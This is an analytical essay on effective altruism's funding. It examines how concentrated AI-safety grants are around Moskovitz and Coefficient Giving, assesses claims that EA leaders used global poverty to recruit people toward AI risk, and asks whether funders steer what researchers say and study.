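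But donors do not always choose the projects. When an outside donor follows Coefficient's advice, the number of donors goes up, but the same staff pick the grants. When Moskovitz gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the donor is the same, but different people recommend the grants. Counting by donor is the right way to test the claim that rich people control the field. If the worry is that a small professional circle controls it, the money should be counted by adviser, which puts Coefficient's share at about 71 percent.

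Manifund's forecasts for 2026 add up to $1.85 billion. If I count each fund separately, the concentration index would fall to 0.33, mainly because the OpenAI Foundation, which gave nothing in 2025, is due to give about $250 million. To count by donor instead, I have to adjust for Moskovitz's money in the two shared funds and for BlueDot's regranting.

With those adjustments, the figure is 0.35 if all of Coefficient's money belongs to the couple, and about 0.24 if a fifth belongs to many other donors.

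On Moore's figures, Coefficient supplied about a third of EA's global health money in 2025, and GiveWell's other donors supplied nearly half. The index for global health is about 0.34 when counted by fund, but it would be nearer 0.1 by donor, provided that none of GiveWell's other donors gave a very large share. AI safety funding was therefore several times more concentrated by donor than global health funding, so EA's general dependence on rich people can't fully explain the difference. AI safety was a new and strange cause that few other philanthropists would support when Coefficient began funding it in 2015.

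Coefficient's $1 billion gift to GiveWell has narrowed the difference. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* (2026) predicts that the gift will do an enormous amount of good but argues that, if anything, it makes the concentration of power worse. Its writer works for a competing global health fund and discloses the conflict.

For a comparison outside EA, Coefficient prefers climate change, which received $9 billion to $15 billion from philanthropists in 2023. Coefficient estimates that this was about 20 times what AI safety received in 2024. The comparison measures size rather than concentration, and a large field can be concentrated too, but it does show that a funder can dominate a field and still be small. Coefficient gave only $46 million to technical AI-safety research in 2024, before more than tripling that amount the next year.

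The climate estimate also implies that AI safety received between $450 million and $750 million in 2024. Manifund's total for 2025, after a year of fast growth, is only $573 million, so Coefficient seems to count money that Manifund doesn't. If the field received $1 billion in 2025, Coefficient's share was about 41 percent, not 71 percent.

### The search for other donors

Coefficient has itself argued that the field needs more funders, especially for policy work, where a group's donors affect who will listen to it. It says that right-of-centre groups benefit from recognisably right-of-centre funders, and that groups working on European policy benefit from European ones. Many of its leading grantees want no single source to provide more than a minority of their budgets. If a group sets its limit at half, each dollar from someone else lets it accept another dollar from Good Ventures.

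It also admits to mistakes that a more varied field might have corrected. It was slow to see that better AI models had made technical safety research more worthwhile. It was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, a pooled fund started by a former BlackRock portfolio manager, was already paying for some of this research.

Coefficient's appeal for other funders counts against the idea that the couple want to keep control. But Coefficient is also advertising its own services. It offers to build lists of grants for anyone giving at least $250,000 a year, and by October 2025 it was advising more than 20 donors to AI safety. If they all take its advice, grantees will have more funders but not many more independent judges of their work. However, Coefficient also refers donors to Longview and the Tactical Opportunities Fund, and welcomes the fact that both give advice independently.

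Coefficient has had some success in attracting donors other than Good Ventures. They gave more than $100 million through it in 2024, according to its announcement of the new name (Coefficient Giving (2025)), and more than twice that in 2025. Tuna told Stanford PACS (2026), a university centre that studies philanthropy, that she had always hoped the organisation would serve other donors.

Some newer funders are more independent. The Astralis Foundation pools money from over a dozen donors, says none of them dominates, and takes nothing from major AI companies or their employees. It aims to distribute about $100 million in 2026. In September the German investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million over three to seven years through his own foundation. The OpenAI Foundation will be much larger than either, but it owns a large stake in OpenAI. A group that turns to it to rely less on Moskovitz will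 instead depend on a part-owner of an AI company.

Having more donors may not make the funding more secure, either. Austin Chen, Manifund's founder, suspects in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026) that much of Tallinn's and Moskovitz's wealth depends on AI. The same is true of the OpenAI Foundation and of donors who got rich from Anthropic shares. If the value of AI companies collapsed, funders who look independent of one another could all have to cut their grants at once.

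## Did the founders hide an interest in AI behind charity for the poor?

Some critics argue that the founders of effective altruism never cared most about global poverty, and used it to attract people they hoped to interest in AI later. Mollie Gleiberman, then a doctoral student in development policy at Antwerp, makes the most careful version of this argument in *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of 'doing good'* (2023), which is part of a book-length study.

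She spent four years reading what effective altruists wrote online, without joining in. She collected more than 12,000 texts and used 4,836 of them for the paper. About a quarter of these came from three forums: the EA Forum, LessWrong and Felicifia. She interviewed nobody, because she expected members to be less candid with an outsider than with each other. That reason is sensible, but without interviews she couldn't ask the writers what they had meant. She also doesn't report how many of the texts fit her reading.

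### One vocabulary with two meanings

Gleiberman argues that, from the beginning, EA's leaders told the public about global poverty in popular books, columns and talks, while they and the most committed members discussed AI and existential risk on the forums. She thinks they always put AI and existential risk first.

The founders could use the same words for both causes. Gleiberman borrows the term "glittering generalities" from a 1939 study of propaganda to describe words that people approve of without examining closely. "Impartiality" is one of her examples. Newcomers learn that it means a child in a distant country matters as much as a child next door, while committed members take it to mean that people born in a million years matter as much as people alive today. "Evidence and reason" can likewise mean a randomised trial of bed nets or a rough estimate of the expected value of preventing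 extinction. Someone who has accepted the first meaning can easily move to the second, and Gleiberman thinks the leaders relied on this.

Defenders reply that people who all want to do the most good will naturally set different priorities if their assumptions differ, without anyone hiding their aims. Someone who thinks that nobody can reliably influence the distant future will probably buy bed nets. Someone who thinks that we can influence it, that it matters more than anything else, and that preventing extinction is the best way to improve it will probably work on AI.

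This is a good defence of the words, but it doesn't clear everyone who used them. A speaker who has already reached the second conclusion but only ever mentions the first gives listeners a false idea of what the speaker believes.

Gleiberman's division between the public and the core risks being circular. She calls people who joined to fight poverty "grassroots effective altruists" and places them on the edge of the movement, though she admits that some deeply involved members still put poverty or animals first. Finding that the core is interested in AI proves less the more a critic defines the core by that interest.

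### What the founders believed, and when

Toby Ord did have early links to Nick Bostrom. Ord has written that Bostrom probably introduced him to existential risk on the day they met, in 2003. According to Gleiberman, Ord was working with Bostrom by 2004, and was a researcher at Bostrom's institute in 2007, when he thought of Giving What We Can. Bostrom also helped design its first logo.

Nick Beckstead helped start the first American chapter of Giving What We Can in 2010, and he was reading Bostrom on existential risk that same year. He later won an essay contest at Bostrom's institute, and in 2013 he finished a dissertation on the overwhelming importance of the far future. Yet when journalists interviewed him about his giving, he talked about poor people in distant countries.

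In June 2012, four months after the Centre for Effective Altruism's formal launch, Will MacAskill wrote on Felicifia that new effective altruists tended to start with poverty or animal suffering, and that the arguments about existential risk often convinced them later. So at least one founder already knew about this shift, which critics would later describe as a trap, and approved of it.

This is harder to reconcile with what MacAskill told the public ten years later. While promoting *What We Owe the Future* in 2022, he wrote that the thought of helping unknown future people had "initially left me cold". In the book he said he had tried to make the case for longtermism "that would have convinced me a decade ago". Yet a decade earlier he was already writing about how often people came round to existential risk. Both accounts could be true, since a person can take an argument seriously for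 years before accepting it, but readers of the book would not have guessed how early he became interested.

None of this shows that poverty was a pretext. We would expect Ord to have a job with Bostrom whether he hid his priorities or had two interests. Beckstead was speaking for a group whose pledge in 2011 was to give to organisations that "fight poverty in developing countries", so we would expect him to talk about poverty.

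The evidence is also mostly about people at Oxford and their friends online. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, who started GiveWell in New York, do not appear among Gleiberman's examples of early followers of Bostrom. She quotes Karnofsky telling GiveWell's board in 2013 that he had never thought evidence was the only way to do the most good, and she treats this as rewriting history. But someone can recommend proven charities to donors without believing that nothing else works. Karnofsky wrote in 2021 that his views on AI were very far from where he had expected to end up. If that is true, GiveWell can't have been a front for those views.

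The most damaging document is a 2011 exchange on Felicifia. A high-school student noticed that the careers project, soon to become 80,000 Hours, always talked about "lives saved". A leader of Giving What We Can, writing as Utilitymonster, replied that this was exactly right, and that the project should talk about lives saved in public and "let hardcore members hear about x-risk". If an excellent opportunity to reduce existential risk came up, the leader added, the project could then direct resources there.

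Here someone with influence advises telling newcomers one thing and committed members another. Gleiberman's own ethical rules prevented her from naming the writer, so readers can't tell whether the writer was a founder. As with Richard Olney's letter about the railroads, we also need evidence of what happened next. By May 2012, according to an archived page that Gleiberman herself cites, the 80,000 Hours website was presenting Bostrom's institute to visitors as a cause. So if the project ever followed Utilitymonster's advice strictly, it did not do so for long.

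### The funnel

Gleiberman calls the two levels "a deliberate strategy". Her main evidence for how it worked is *The funnel model*, a 2018 post by the Centre for Effective Altruism. The centre took the idea from sales, where many people are slightly interested in a product, fewer read about it, and fewer still buy it. A business can look for the stage where it loses the most people and work on that.

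The centre divided its audience into six levels and matched its own projects to the steps between them:

| Level | Who is in it | How the centre helped people to the next level |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | People who might like EA but have barely met it | A newsletter and local groups |
| Followers | People who understand some of the main ideas | Local groups, Giving What We Can, regional conferences and articles |
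| Participants | People who use the ideas, for example in their giving | EA Global conferences and internships |
| Contributors | People who help the community, for example by running a group | Grants, personal coaching and small events |
| Core | People who devote most of their resources to the ideas | No direct effort, though it held events for leaders |
| Leadership | Heads of major organisations and leading thinkers | None, as this is the last level |

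A student might sign up for the newsletter, join a university group, take a giving pledge, attend a conference and then get career coaching. Some people stop or leave at each step. In 2018 the centre was concentrating on helping contributors become core members, and said it was not focusing on people who had only just heard of EA.

The centre's post does not mention poverty or AI. Its funnel measures how involved people are, so someone could reach the last stage while caring only about malaria. *The Concentric Circles model*, which defines the levels, allows a person to belong to the core by earning to give, a practice that has paid for many bed nets. The centre also wrote that people at every stage should understand EA as accurately as possible, because they would pass that understanding on to others. This is some evidence against a deliberate deception, although organisations do not always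 follow their own instructions.

Critics argue more convincingly that a funnel can lead people to AI without naming any cause, because of whom they meet as they get more involved. If the coaches, speakers and grantmakers near the bottom mostly think AI is the top priority, people who go further will spend more time with those who think so. The centre's own figures show that its conferences gave existential risk far more main-stage time in 2023 than global health.

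The dates are also a problem for Gleiberman's argument. By her account, the centre concentrated on broad, poverty-based publicity between about 2013 and 2016. It published the funnel in 2018, when it had turned to people who were already involved. The post is good evidence of how the centre's staff thought that year, but weak evidence of what the founders planned in 2011. The funnel also wasn't the only model in use inside the movement for long. Agarwalla and Khandelwal argued on the EA Forum that it had important limitations and proposed another.

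### "From day one"

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher, uses much of the same material to make a harsher charge in Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch*. She calls EA a Trojan horse, writes that the founders planned "from day one" to mislead donors and new members, and suggests that they used EA to persuade people to help them get rich. Gleiberman, by contrast, has no doubt that everyone working in EA sincerely believes they are doing good. But sincerity doesn't rule out deception, because a person who sincerely believes that AI threatens everyone alive can decide for that reason to recruit people in the name of another cause.

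Weiss-Blatt quotes several writers on this question. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that he valued the rest of EA only because it eventually got more people involved in "the actual plot", meaning existential risk. Two years later he argued that existential risk could not be the public face of EA, because only sending money to Africa was immediately recognisable as good. Scott Alexander, who writes the rationalist blog Slate Star Codex, agreed that "we should be kind of quiet about it in public-facing spaces". The blogger Ozy Brennan complained in 2017 that people who gave only to Yudkowsky's institute were writing introductions to EA full of examples about poverty.

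But Yudkowsky and Alexander did not found EA. Yudkowsky had his own institute and his own cause years before EA had a name, and he was explaining what he hoped to get from the new movement. His remarks show that an influential ally saw poverty as useful publicity, but they cannot show what MacAskill and Ord planned. Nor had everyone agreed on a public message. Rob Bensinger, who worked for Yudkowsky's institute, doubted in 2016 that malaria nets should be the public face of EA, and suggested talking more about subjects between poverty and AI, such as biosecurity.

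MacAskill is the only founder whom Weiss-Blatt quotes against himself. In November 2012 he wrote on LessWrong that "if you take the arguments about x-risk seriously", reducing existential risk is far more important than fighting poverty. He added that saving a life in the developing world was still a good thing to do. Weiss-Blatt includes the "if" clause when she first quotes the sentence but omits it in her conclusion, so the sentence there reads as an admission that he put existential risk first.

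Weiss-Blatt also says that the centre stated in 2018 that getting a few people all the way through the funnel matters more than moving everyone one step. Gleiberman traces the line to a 2019 page on a website that the centre maintained. The page, a guide called *A model of an EA group*, advises student groups, and its writer calls it just one model. Weiss-Blatt offers no evidence for the suggestion that the founders did all this to get rich.

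Both critics also quote Oliver Habryka, who wrote in 2021 that EA shouldn't drop everything except longtermism because that would break "some implicit promises" to the outside world. They take this as concern for public image, but Habryka wrote about keeping promises, which is a better motive. His worry still partly supports the critics, because people only worry about breaking a promise if they think someone relied on it.

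### What the surveys can tell us

If the strategy worked as critics describe, people should join the community caring about poverty and shift their focus to AI as they become more involved. Several surveys fit that pattern, but they also fit other explanations.

Hurford and Barnett (2017), in *Have EA priorities changed over time*, matched 184 people who had answered both the 2015 and 2017 surveys. Between the surveys, 36 people raised AI to a top or near-top priority and 7 lowered it. For global poverty, 9 raised it and 17 lowered it. Some people did change their minds, but mostly by adding AI to their priorities, and few dropped global poverty altogether.

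Gleiberman quotes this survey for the claim that new members usually begin with poverty and later find AI more appealing, but Hurford and Barnett present that claim as a common belief in the community and then test it. They found some support for it but warned that the data were not entirely clear. Newcomers were less keen on global poverty than veterans in 2015 and keener in 2017. If poverty had been used to attract people from the start, one would expect newcomers to be keener on it than veterans in both years.

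Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019* asked people whether they had changed cause since joining, and 42 percent of the 1,944 who answered had. Among those who changed, 57 percent had left global poverty, and a little over half now chose the long-term future. But about 45 percent of all the people who chose the long-term future in 2019 had never changed cause, so they did not come to it from global poverty.

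Pedersen and Moss give the newest figures in *EA Survey 2024 cause prioritization*. AI and global health tied as the highest-rated causes, and how engaged people felt with EA was the strongest predictor of their priorities. Highly engaged people would give 38.9 percent of EA's resources to longtermist causes and 29.6 percent to helping people in the near term, compared with 29.7 and 45.8 percent among less engaged people. The difference is considerable, but highly engaged people would still spend nearly a third of the money on people alive now, and a further share on animals. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that EA's core members see helping the poor as mere publicity.

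Animal welfare poses another difficulty for the theory. AI and animal welfare are the only causes whose ratings have risen steadily since the surveys first included them, according to Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*. Highly engaged people rate both causes more highly than other people do. If leaders designed the movement to lead people to AI, that doesn't seem to explain why highly engaged people also give animal welfare higher ratings.

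Comparing newcomers with veterans can't show why they differ. Suppose that of every 100 newcomers, 70 prefer global poverty and 30 prefer AI, while the veterans are evenly split. At least three histories would produce this:

- Persuasion. The veterans also started at 70 to 30, and then 20 of them changed their minds.
- Departure. They started at 70 to 30 and nobody changed their mind, but 40 of the 70 who preferred poverty left.
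- Selection. They were evenly split when they joined, because the movement attracted different people in those years.

A single survey would give the same results in all three cases. Following the same people over time, as Hurford and Barnett did, helps distinguish them, but only for people who stayed and answered twice. Someone who joined to fight malaria, felt tricked and left in 2016 isn't in the data. Engagement is also hard to interpret, because people who already cared about AI may have become more involved once they found more jobs and events that suited them.

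Even clear proof that people were persuaded would not settle the main question, because good arguments and social pressure both change minds. Rethink Priorities found that people who had received 80,000 Hours coaching were 15 percentage points more likely to choose the long-term future, after adjusting for other differences. The coaches may have convinced them, or people who already favored it may have sought coaching. Austin Chen, who later founded Manifund, described both argument and social pressure in a 2020 forum comment that Techdirt quotes. Chen wrote that the case for longtermism seemed well argued, but that the smart people in EA all seemed to believe it, which created "a vague obligation to join in too".

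### 80,000 Hours drops the ambiguity

The careers charity has changed its priorities more openly than most. It started by explaining how a banker could save lives by donating. By 2016, as Gleiberman acknowledges, it ranked AI and other existential risks at the top of its public list of the world's most pressing problems, and it has kept them there.

Niel Bowerman (2025), in *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, announced on March 20 that the charity would put its new effort into helping people prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The charity's stated reason was that AI companies might plausibly build AGI by 2030. Its older material on other causes would stay online, but about 80 percent of its new podcasts and articles would be about AGI, according to *80000 Hours pivots to AI and how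 EA should handle community*, a post by a young newcomer. The newcomer thought the change might be justified, but was uneasy about how little the charity had consulted or explained.

The 2025 announcement is little evidence of what 80,000 Hours intended in 2011, though critics could read it as revealing a hidden aim. A charity that had always wanted to work only on AI would have made the same announcement as one that changed course because AI was improving quickly. Jess Binksmith, who works at 80,000 Hours, hoped that the explicit focus would make its website "more clear and transparent about our views". That is a welcome aim, and also a mild admission that the website could have been clearer.

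### Can founders capture their own movement?

If Gleiberman is right that the founders put AI first from the beginning, they had no earlier purpose to abandon, and so there was nothing to capture. Suppose the rich brewer had started the river groups himself to test for lead, but advertised for people to pick up litter. The volunteers could fairly complain that he had misled them, but not that he had captured the groups.

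So her account undermines the more familiar complaint, which Quillette makes, that AI displaced the poor. That complaint assumes EA was about poverty until somebody changed it, while her account implies it was already about AI and somebody disguised it. Both can't be true of the same people at the same time, though each might be true of a different organisation.

The charge of capture holds only if the movement belonged to its members as well as its founders. Gleiberman rejects this, saying that EA is, essentially, what the people who created it and lead it say it is. But members of Giving What We Can signed and acted on a written pledge about poverty, and Utilitymonster estimated in 2011 that only 10 to 15 percent of its general membership were heavily interested in existential risk. If the members' purpose counts, the focus on poverty came first, and leaders who wanted to redirect them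 could have captured the movement.

Any shift from global poverty to AI involved people's careers and attention more than small donors' money, and the surveys can't show how much of it the leaders caused. Donors outside Coefficient Giving still gave mainly to global health in 2025. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who paid for most of the growth in AI funding, did not need appeals about global poverty to lead them to it.

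### When does choosing examples become manipulation?

The charge of manipulation is stronger than the charge of capture, because it depends on concealment and not on a prior purpose.

The usual defence is that the material was public, and this does show that the interest in AI was not a secret. MacAskill, Yudkowsky and Utilitymonster all wrote on open forums. The centre published its models of the community and pointed its mailing list to them in *CEA update, May 2018*. Peter Singer's 2015 book on effective altruism, written for a general audience, ended with a chapter on extinction risks and the case for friendly AI.

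However, this doesn't show that people understood the founders' interest in AI. Someone who watched a talk about malaria had no reason to search an obscure utilitarian forum. Even Singer treated the AI discussions as the "further reaches" of philosophical conversation, and Gleiberman thinks Singer took his younger colleagues' interest for a thought experiment. If Singer misjudged how serious they were, an ordinary reader probably would have too.

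How much this matters depends on what the person was deciding. A donor who pays a malaria charity for bed nets and gets them has lost nothing, even if the fundraiser, or the writer of the article that persuaded them, cared more about AI. Jonas Vollmer, who helped run the fundraising group Raising for Effective Giving, said in 2018 that it prioritised the long-term future, but that it was "much easier to fundraise for poverty charities". Neither Gleiberman nor Weiss-Blatt shows that anyone spent donations meant for poverty charities on AI.

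A student choosing a career has more to lose. Sam Hilton, a former community builder, wrote in 2020 of feeling that an 80,000 Hours coach had "a hidden agenda" to push AI. Someone who asks for impartial career advice is entitled to know if the adviser has already reached a conclusion. The facts are mixed here too, because the charity's website had by then ranked AI first for four years. Whether a coach was manipulating the student depends on whether they mentioned the ranking at the start or pretended to have an open mind.

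The clearest case of concealment would be an organiser who told newcomers that EA was about poverty in order to convert them later. A former employee of an EA organisation said in 2017 that they had heard people say this with a "wink, nod". The report is anonymous and second-hand, but it matches Utilitymonster's advice, and other members described the same suspicion. Jan Kulveit, who joined in 2016, was happy to find that the core cared about the far future, but uneasy that the arrangement somewhat resembled "a conspiracy or a church".

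Other members disagree. One who joined because of GiveWell's charities wrote in 2022 that it took several years to accept longtermism, "but I never felt duped". Such testimony deserves weight because it comes from the people the strategy supposedly worked on. But these are members who stayed, and people who had been successfully manipulated wouldn't feel duped either.

By 2019 some organisers were trying to stop the practice. A guide for local groups warned that talking only about poverty could mislead people and feel like a "bait and switch", and advised organisers to mention a wide range of causes from the start. It added that they could still spend more time on one issue, and that poverty and animal welfare were easier to discuss.

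The evidence supports the claim that some influential people recommended misleading emphasis, especially before 2017, and that some recruits felt misled, but it does not establish that the founders agreed on a plan to deceive. Establishing that would take a message in which Ord or MacAskill told staff to hide the interest in AI from newcomers, or a draft from which they had removed AI for that reason. Gleiberman's thousands of texts were all public, so they are unlikely to contain such evidence.

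## Do the main funders control what people in these movements say and work on?

A donor who pays for most of a field can change what people in it say and study without giving anyone an order. Critics of Dustin Moskovitz, Cari Tuna and their advisers at Coefficient Giving describe four ways this might happen. Different evidence would show each of them:

| Route | How it works | What would show it |
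|---|---|---|
| Choosing whom to fund | The donor pays for some work, and other work shrinks or stops | Projects lose money because of the donor's tastes, though their quality hasn't changed |
| Self-censorship | People who need grants avoid saying what they think the donor would dislike | They soften or abandon drafts for that reason, or speak more freely once they no longer need the money |
| Jobs and conferences | People close to the donor decide whom to hire, train and invite | They turn away qualified people because of their opinions |
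| Setting the questions | Prizes, training and calls for proposals favour certain problems | Researchers change subject when the money arrives, and change back when it stops |

Agreement with the donor isn't in the last column because, as the earlier odds showed, it proves very little.

### The causes that Good Ventures dropped

In 2024 Good Ventures decided to stop funding a handful of areas that together received less than 5 percent of its annual grants. It also no longer planned to take on new causes in the near term. Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient, shared the news on the EA Forum and apologised to the grantees losing funding and for his organisation's failure to foresee the change. He wrote that his staff would from then on need a stronger case for any grant likely to take up much of Good Ventures' attention.

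Berger gave only one example of these areas, research into whether AI systems could have moral standing. His staff had wanted to explore it, but Good Ventures did not want to fund it. One commenter added work on wild animals and on invertebrates such as farmed shrimp. Oliver Habryka thought the policy looked more like a blacklist covering the whole rationalist community. Moskovitz replied that he had first tried to be selective but couldn't tell in advance which grants would turn out badly.

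A 5 percent cut in Good Ventures' grants can remove most of the money from a subject that has few other donors. Habryka estimated the grants it makes on Coefficient's advice at about $600 million a year, so 5 percent would be about $30 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, the third-largest funder of AI safety, gave only slightly more than $30 million in 2025.

Moskovitz defended the decision at length in the comments, from an account he has since deleted. Good Ventures has no staff of its own, according to Stanford PACS, so the couple must deal with much of the trouble a grant causes themselves. Moskovitz wrote that he had less energy, attention and political influence to spare than money. His example was a 2019 grant to a group that later supported Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's controversial district attorney. Moskovitz hadn't voted for Boudin, but people in the city kept blaming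 him after he explained this.

He dropped particular subjects for different reasons. He had thought about insects for a long time and still wasn't convinced they should get money ahead of chickens, cows and pigs. He expected research on digital minds to be valuable, but feared it would make people think the case for AI safety depended on machines becoming conscious, as in the *Terminator* films. He hoped someone else would fund it. He was also tired of discovering he had funded a platform for someone he loathed.

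It is well documented that funders influence these movements by choosing whom to fund. The donor's preferences overrode those of his own advisers. Berger confirmed that Good Ventures had decided without deferring to Coefficient, and agreed that his staff would lose a "non-trivial" part of what they considered their most valuable grants.

Moskovitz wanted to stop funding work on shrimp welfare, not to change anyone's mind about it. His decision to stop funding research on digital minds came closer to steering opinion, because he objected partly to how the research would make AI safety look.

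On October 1, 2025, Coefficient reported that Good Ventures was again open to supporting work on digital minds. Good Ventures would also consider, case by case, a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work and some broad research on humanity's future. The update did not mention wild animals or invertebrates. Coefficient said the change was not huge in practice, because by then it was working with more donors. Measuring the effect of the original decision would require knowing whether the researchers found other donors, changed subject or gave up in the meantime.

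### Grants that nobody proposes

Habryka describes a wider effect in *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (2025), a podcast interview with Timothy Telleen-Lawton and a co-host. He says Moskovitz became more concerned about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024. After that, he says, a project had to be good and *obviously* safe for the donor's reputation to get funding, because Coefficient's employees had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions.

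If he is right, a grantmaker who likes an odd project can't easily ask Moskovitz about it, has to guess his reaction, and so never proposes it.

The hosts admit that the interview is one-sided. Coefficient declined to record an episode of its own but sent a written response, which the hosts read out at the end. Habryka also has a grievance against Coefficient, which had stopped funding all of his organisation's work except LessWrong. He says Coefficient's staff also discouraged him for years from building funds that could bring in other donors.

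Still, much of Habryka's account matches what Moskovitz had already written. Moskovitz said he did not trust Coefficient's judgement enough to defer to it. He also accepted Habryka's report that his decisions had had a chilling effect on its staff, though he said he hadn't intended one. But Moskovitz didn't work in the office and was relying on what Habryka told him, so his acceptance is only limited confirmation. The two men disagree mostly about motive. Moskovitz thought "PR risk" was too narrow a description, since he also felt responsible for the effects of his funding.

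Luke Muehlhauser, whose team at Coefficient works on AI policy, gave a different explanation shortly after the 2024 American election. He wrote that Coefficient turns down the vast majority of the projects it sees, and that most of the guesses he had heard about its reasons were wrong. That is a fair warning, since disappointed applicants will look for an explanation other than the quality of their work. But people will also guess when funders don't give reasons, and Moskovitz had refused to explain specific decisions, saying critics would use the information against him.

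One of the rumours was partly true. Muehlhauser's post did not mention Good Ventures' reluctance to fund some conservative groups, but he confirmed it when a reader asked. He said the limits were fuzzy and much narrower than people claimed. He also said money was not the obstacle, because millions of dollars, and maybe tens of millions, were available for more such projects, but his team had searched for years and found only a few that were good enough. Habryka replied that Coefficient didn't know most of the people who could do this work, partly because of its own earlier choices and those of Good Ventures. The team would have found few projects whether good ones were scarce or people were unwilling to approach Coefficient, so the small number doesn't show which explanation is right.

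Habryka and Muehlhauser also disagreed about how much other donors mattered. Habryka thought Good Ventures supplied about 95 percent of the money Coefficient influenced, and Muehlhauser said this was false. Other donors gave at least $100 million through Coefficient in 2024, which would be about a seventh of the total if Good Ventures gave $600 million. But Habryka wanted to leave out money those donors would have given anyway.

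A shortage of staff can also leave good work unfunded. One writer thought Coefficient had perhaps one full-time grantmaker for technical AI safety. Peter Favaloro, who makes grants in that area at Coefficient, agreed in reply that for a year or two it had made too few grants because it had too few grantmakers and struggled to hire more. But when his colleagues looked for opportunities they had missed, they were surprised by how few excellent projects were ready for funding.

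This is a more innocent explanation than a donor's dislike, but influence is still a worry, because each approver's tastes matter more when very few people can approve grants.

### Keeping quiet

Self-censorship usually leaves no published record, but Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp are useful witnesses because they described the pressure on them and published anyway. Their 2021 paper, *Democratising Risk*, criticised existential-risk research for lacking a rigorous and safe method. They called the field's dominant approach "techno-utopian" and argued for more diversity and democracy.

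Cremer and Kemp published the twenty-eighth version of their paper. More than 20 people had reviewed it, about half of them picked because the pair expected them to be sceptical. Many reviewers argued with it fairly. Others, often senior scholars, tried to prevent its publication, mainly for fear of offending funders. According to Cremer and Kemp, these scholars said in private that criticising central figures in EA could make it impossible to get money from sources such as Coefficient. The two say they lost friends, collaborators and mentors over the dispute.

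They do not accuse any funder of threatening them. They wrote that they did not know whether the scholars' fears were warranted. One of them later added that the scholars had offered no convincing evidence and that personal experience with people at Coefficient suggested the opposite.

The funders replied quickly and publicly. Will MacAskill offered to help people find money for critical work. A grantmaker promised not to count the paper against the authors or their institutions. Another commenter wrote that whoever had given the warning "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy", and the head of Effective Altruism Funds said the organization wanted to fund critiques.

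Some readers thought the paper deserved its hostile reviews. One complained that it tried to cover too much and often made claims without arguing for them. Cremer and Kemp thought reviewers had demanded far more proof from them than from anyone with orthodox views. They pointed out that the field had adopted the idea of slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones, although hardly any peer-reviewed research supported it. Both complaints could be right, since reviewers can hold a weak paper to an unfair standard.

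The scholars behaved rather like the river groups' directors in the brewery example, except that here the donor's side then said it would welcome criticism. That promise is worth something, but it is easy to make. Researchers who depend on grants would learn more from seeing critics receive grants.

In January 2023 about ten anonymous effective altruists, most of whom worked on existential risk, made a broader version of the complaint in *Doing EA Better*, a text of more than 20,000 words. They described the movement as hierarchical, insular and very uniform. They argued that it welcomes shallow criticism, such as a proposal to rate some charity programme 12 percent higher, but resists deep criticism, which questions basic assumptions or prominent people. They wrote that critics had to phrase their objections as naive questions and add constant reassurances to be heard.

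The writers believed funders were sincere in saying they valued dissent, but doubted they would keep their word, because they saw few deeply critical projects getting grants and thought grantmakers all had similar opinions. They also cited an entry in an EA criticism contest that had warned about taking money from cryptocurrency billionaires such as Sam Bankman-Fried. The entry won no prize, and its author had used a pseudonym for fear of harming their career.

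None of this shows that funders punished anyone. Few critical projects will get grants if few critics apply, and most entries in any contest lose. The anonymity is good evidence that about ten people were afraid, but they might have been just as afraid even if there was nothing to fear. Another forum member, who had published a serious critique of GiveWell, asked which deep critics other than Cremer and Kemp had suffered. That is a reasonable question, but a list of such critics would leave out people who were too frightened to say anything.

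Another member noticed that the EA Forum had few specific criticisms of Coefficient and started a thread to collect some. It is hard to interpret why there were so few, because forum users did sometimes criticize the forum's largest donor. Berger's 2024 announcement drew 143 comments, many of them unhappy, and one commenter remarked that people in EA complained about Moskovitz more than about anybody else. At least one participant used an anonymous account and refused to reveal any sources.

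Habryka's later dealings with Moskovitz are the best evidence against retaliation. In that same discussion, Habryka told him, under his own name, that his giving was doing the world "pretty huge harm". Moskovitz still put money into Habryka's Lightcone Commons in 2026. But Habryka was well known and could also turn to Jaan Tallinn for funding. A junior researcher living from one short grant to the next might not be very reassured by his example.

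So far, the evidence that people censor themselves to please the funders is testimony from people who had little to gain by giving it. The testimony is believable, but nobody has produced a draft that its author changed out of fear of Coefficient.

### Jobs, friends and invitations

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that AI safety researchers, funders and AI company staff in the San Francisco Bay Area often live together, date each other and share offices. The programmes that train new researchers depend on the same small group of donors. One of them, MATS, now gets about 20 times as many applications as it did three years ago and is nearly as hard to get into as Harvard.

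Such a circle can exclude outsiders without anyone objecting to their opinions. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was choosing members for a new team, told Transformer that it was much easier to take someone he already knew than to vet a stranger from the internet. Many employers would say the same, but if the people he knows mostly agree with each other, the new team probably will too.

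The member who asked for criticisms of Coefficient made a stronger accusation, that close or even intimate ties to its employees seemed almost necessary to get substantial funding for technical alignment research. The evidence was a list of well-funded organisations, all in the Bay Area. A reply pointed out that the list was a selection, so it couldn't show that groups elsewhere had been shut out. Another explanation in the thread was that people interested in AI safety move to Berkeley because everyone else in the field is there, and some of them then fall in love with grantmakers.

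Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient. The centre received $265,000 from Coefficient in 2021 and 2022, while several other groups received more than $1 million each. Habryka recalled a period when the centre had avoided Coefficient's money because of the conflict of interest. This is only one case, but it shows why a list of relationships isn't enough to show that funders have control.

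*Doing EA Better* makes the more serious charge that employers and grantmakers judge people by their opinions. It argues that "value-aligned", a common term of praise in EA, should mean committed to doing the most good, but in practice means accepting a whole package of views, including longtermism, utilitarianism and a particular approach to existential risk. It says its writers had repeatedly seen grantmakers publicly dismiss scientific work because the scientists weren't value-aligned enough. It gives no names, so readers can't check whether the work was good.

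The evidence of influence is firmer for conferences, since the funder's priorities helped determine the theme of the Centre for Effective Altruism's 2024 Bay Area event. The claim that the donor's circle shut people out for disagreeing is still supported only by testimony.

### Who sets the questions?

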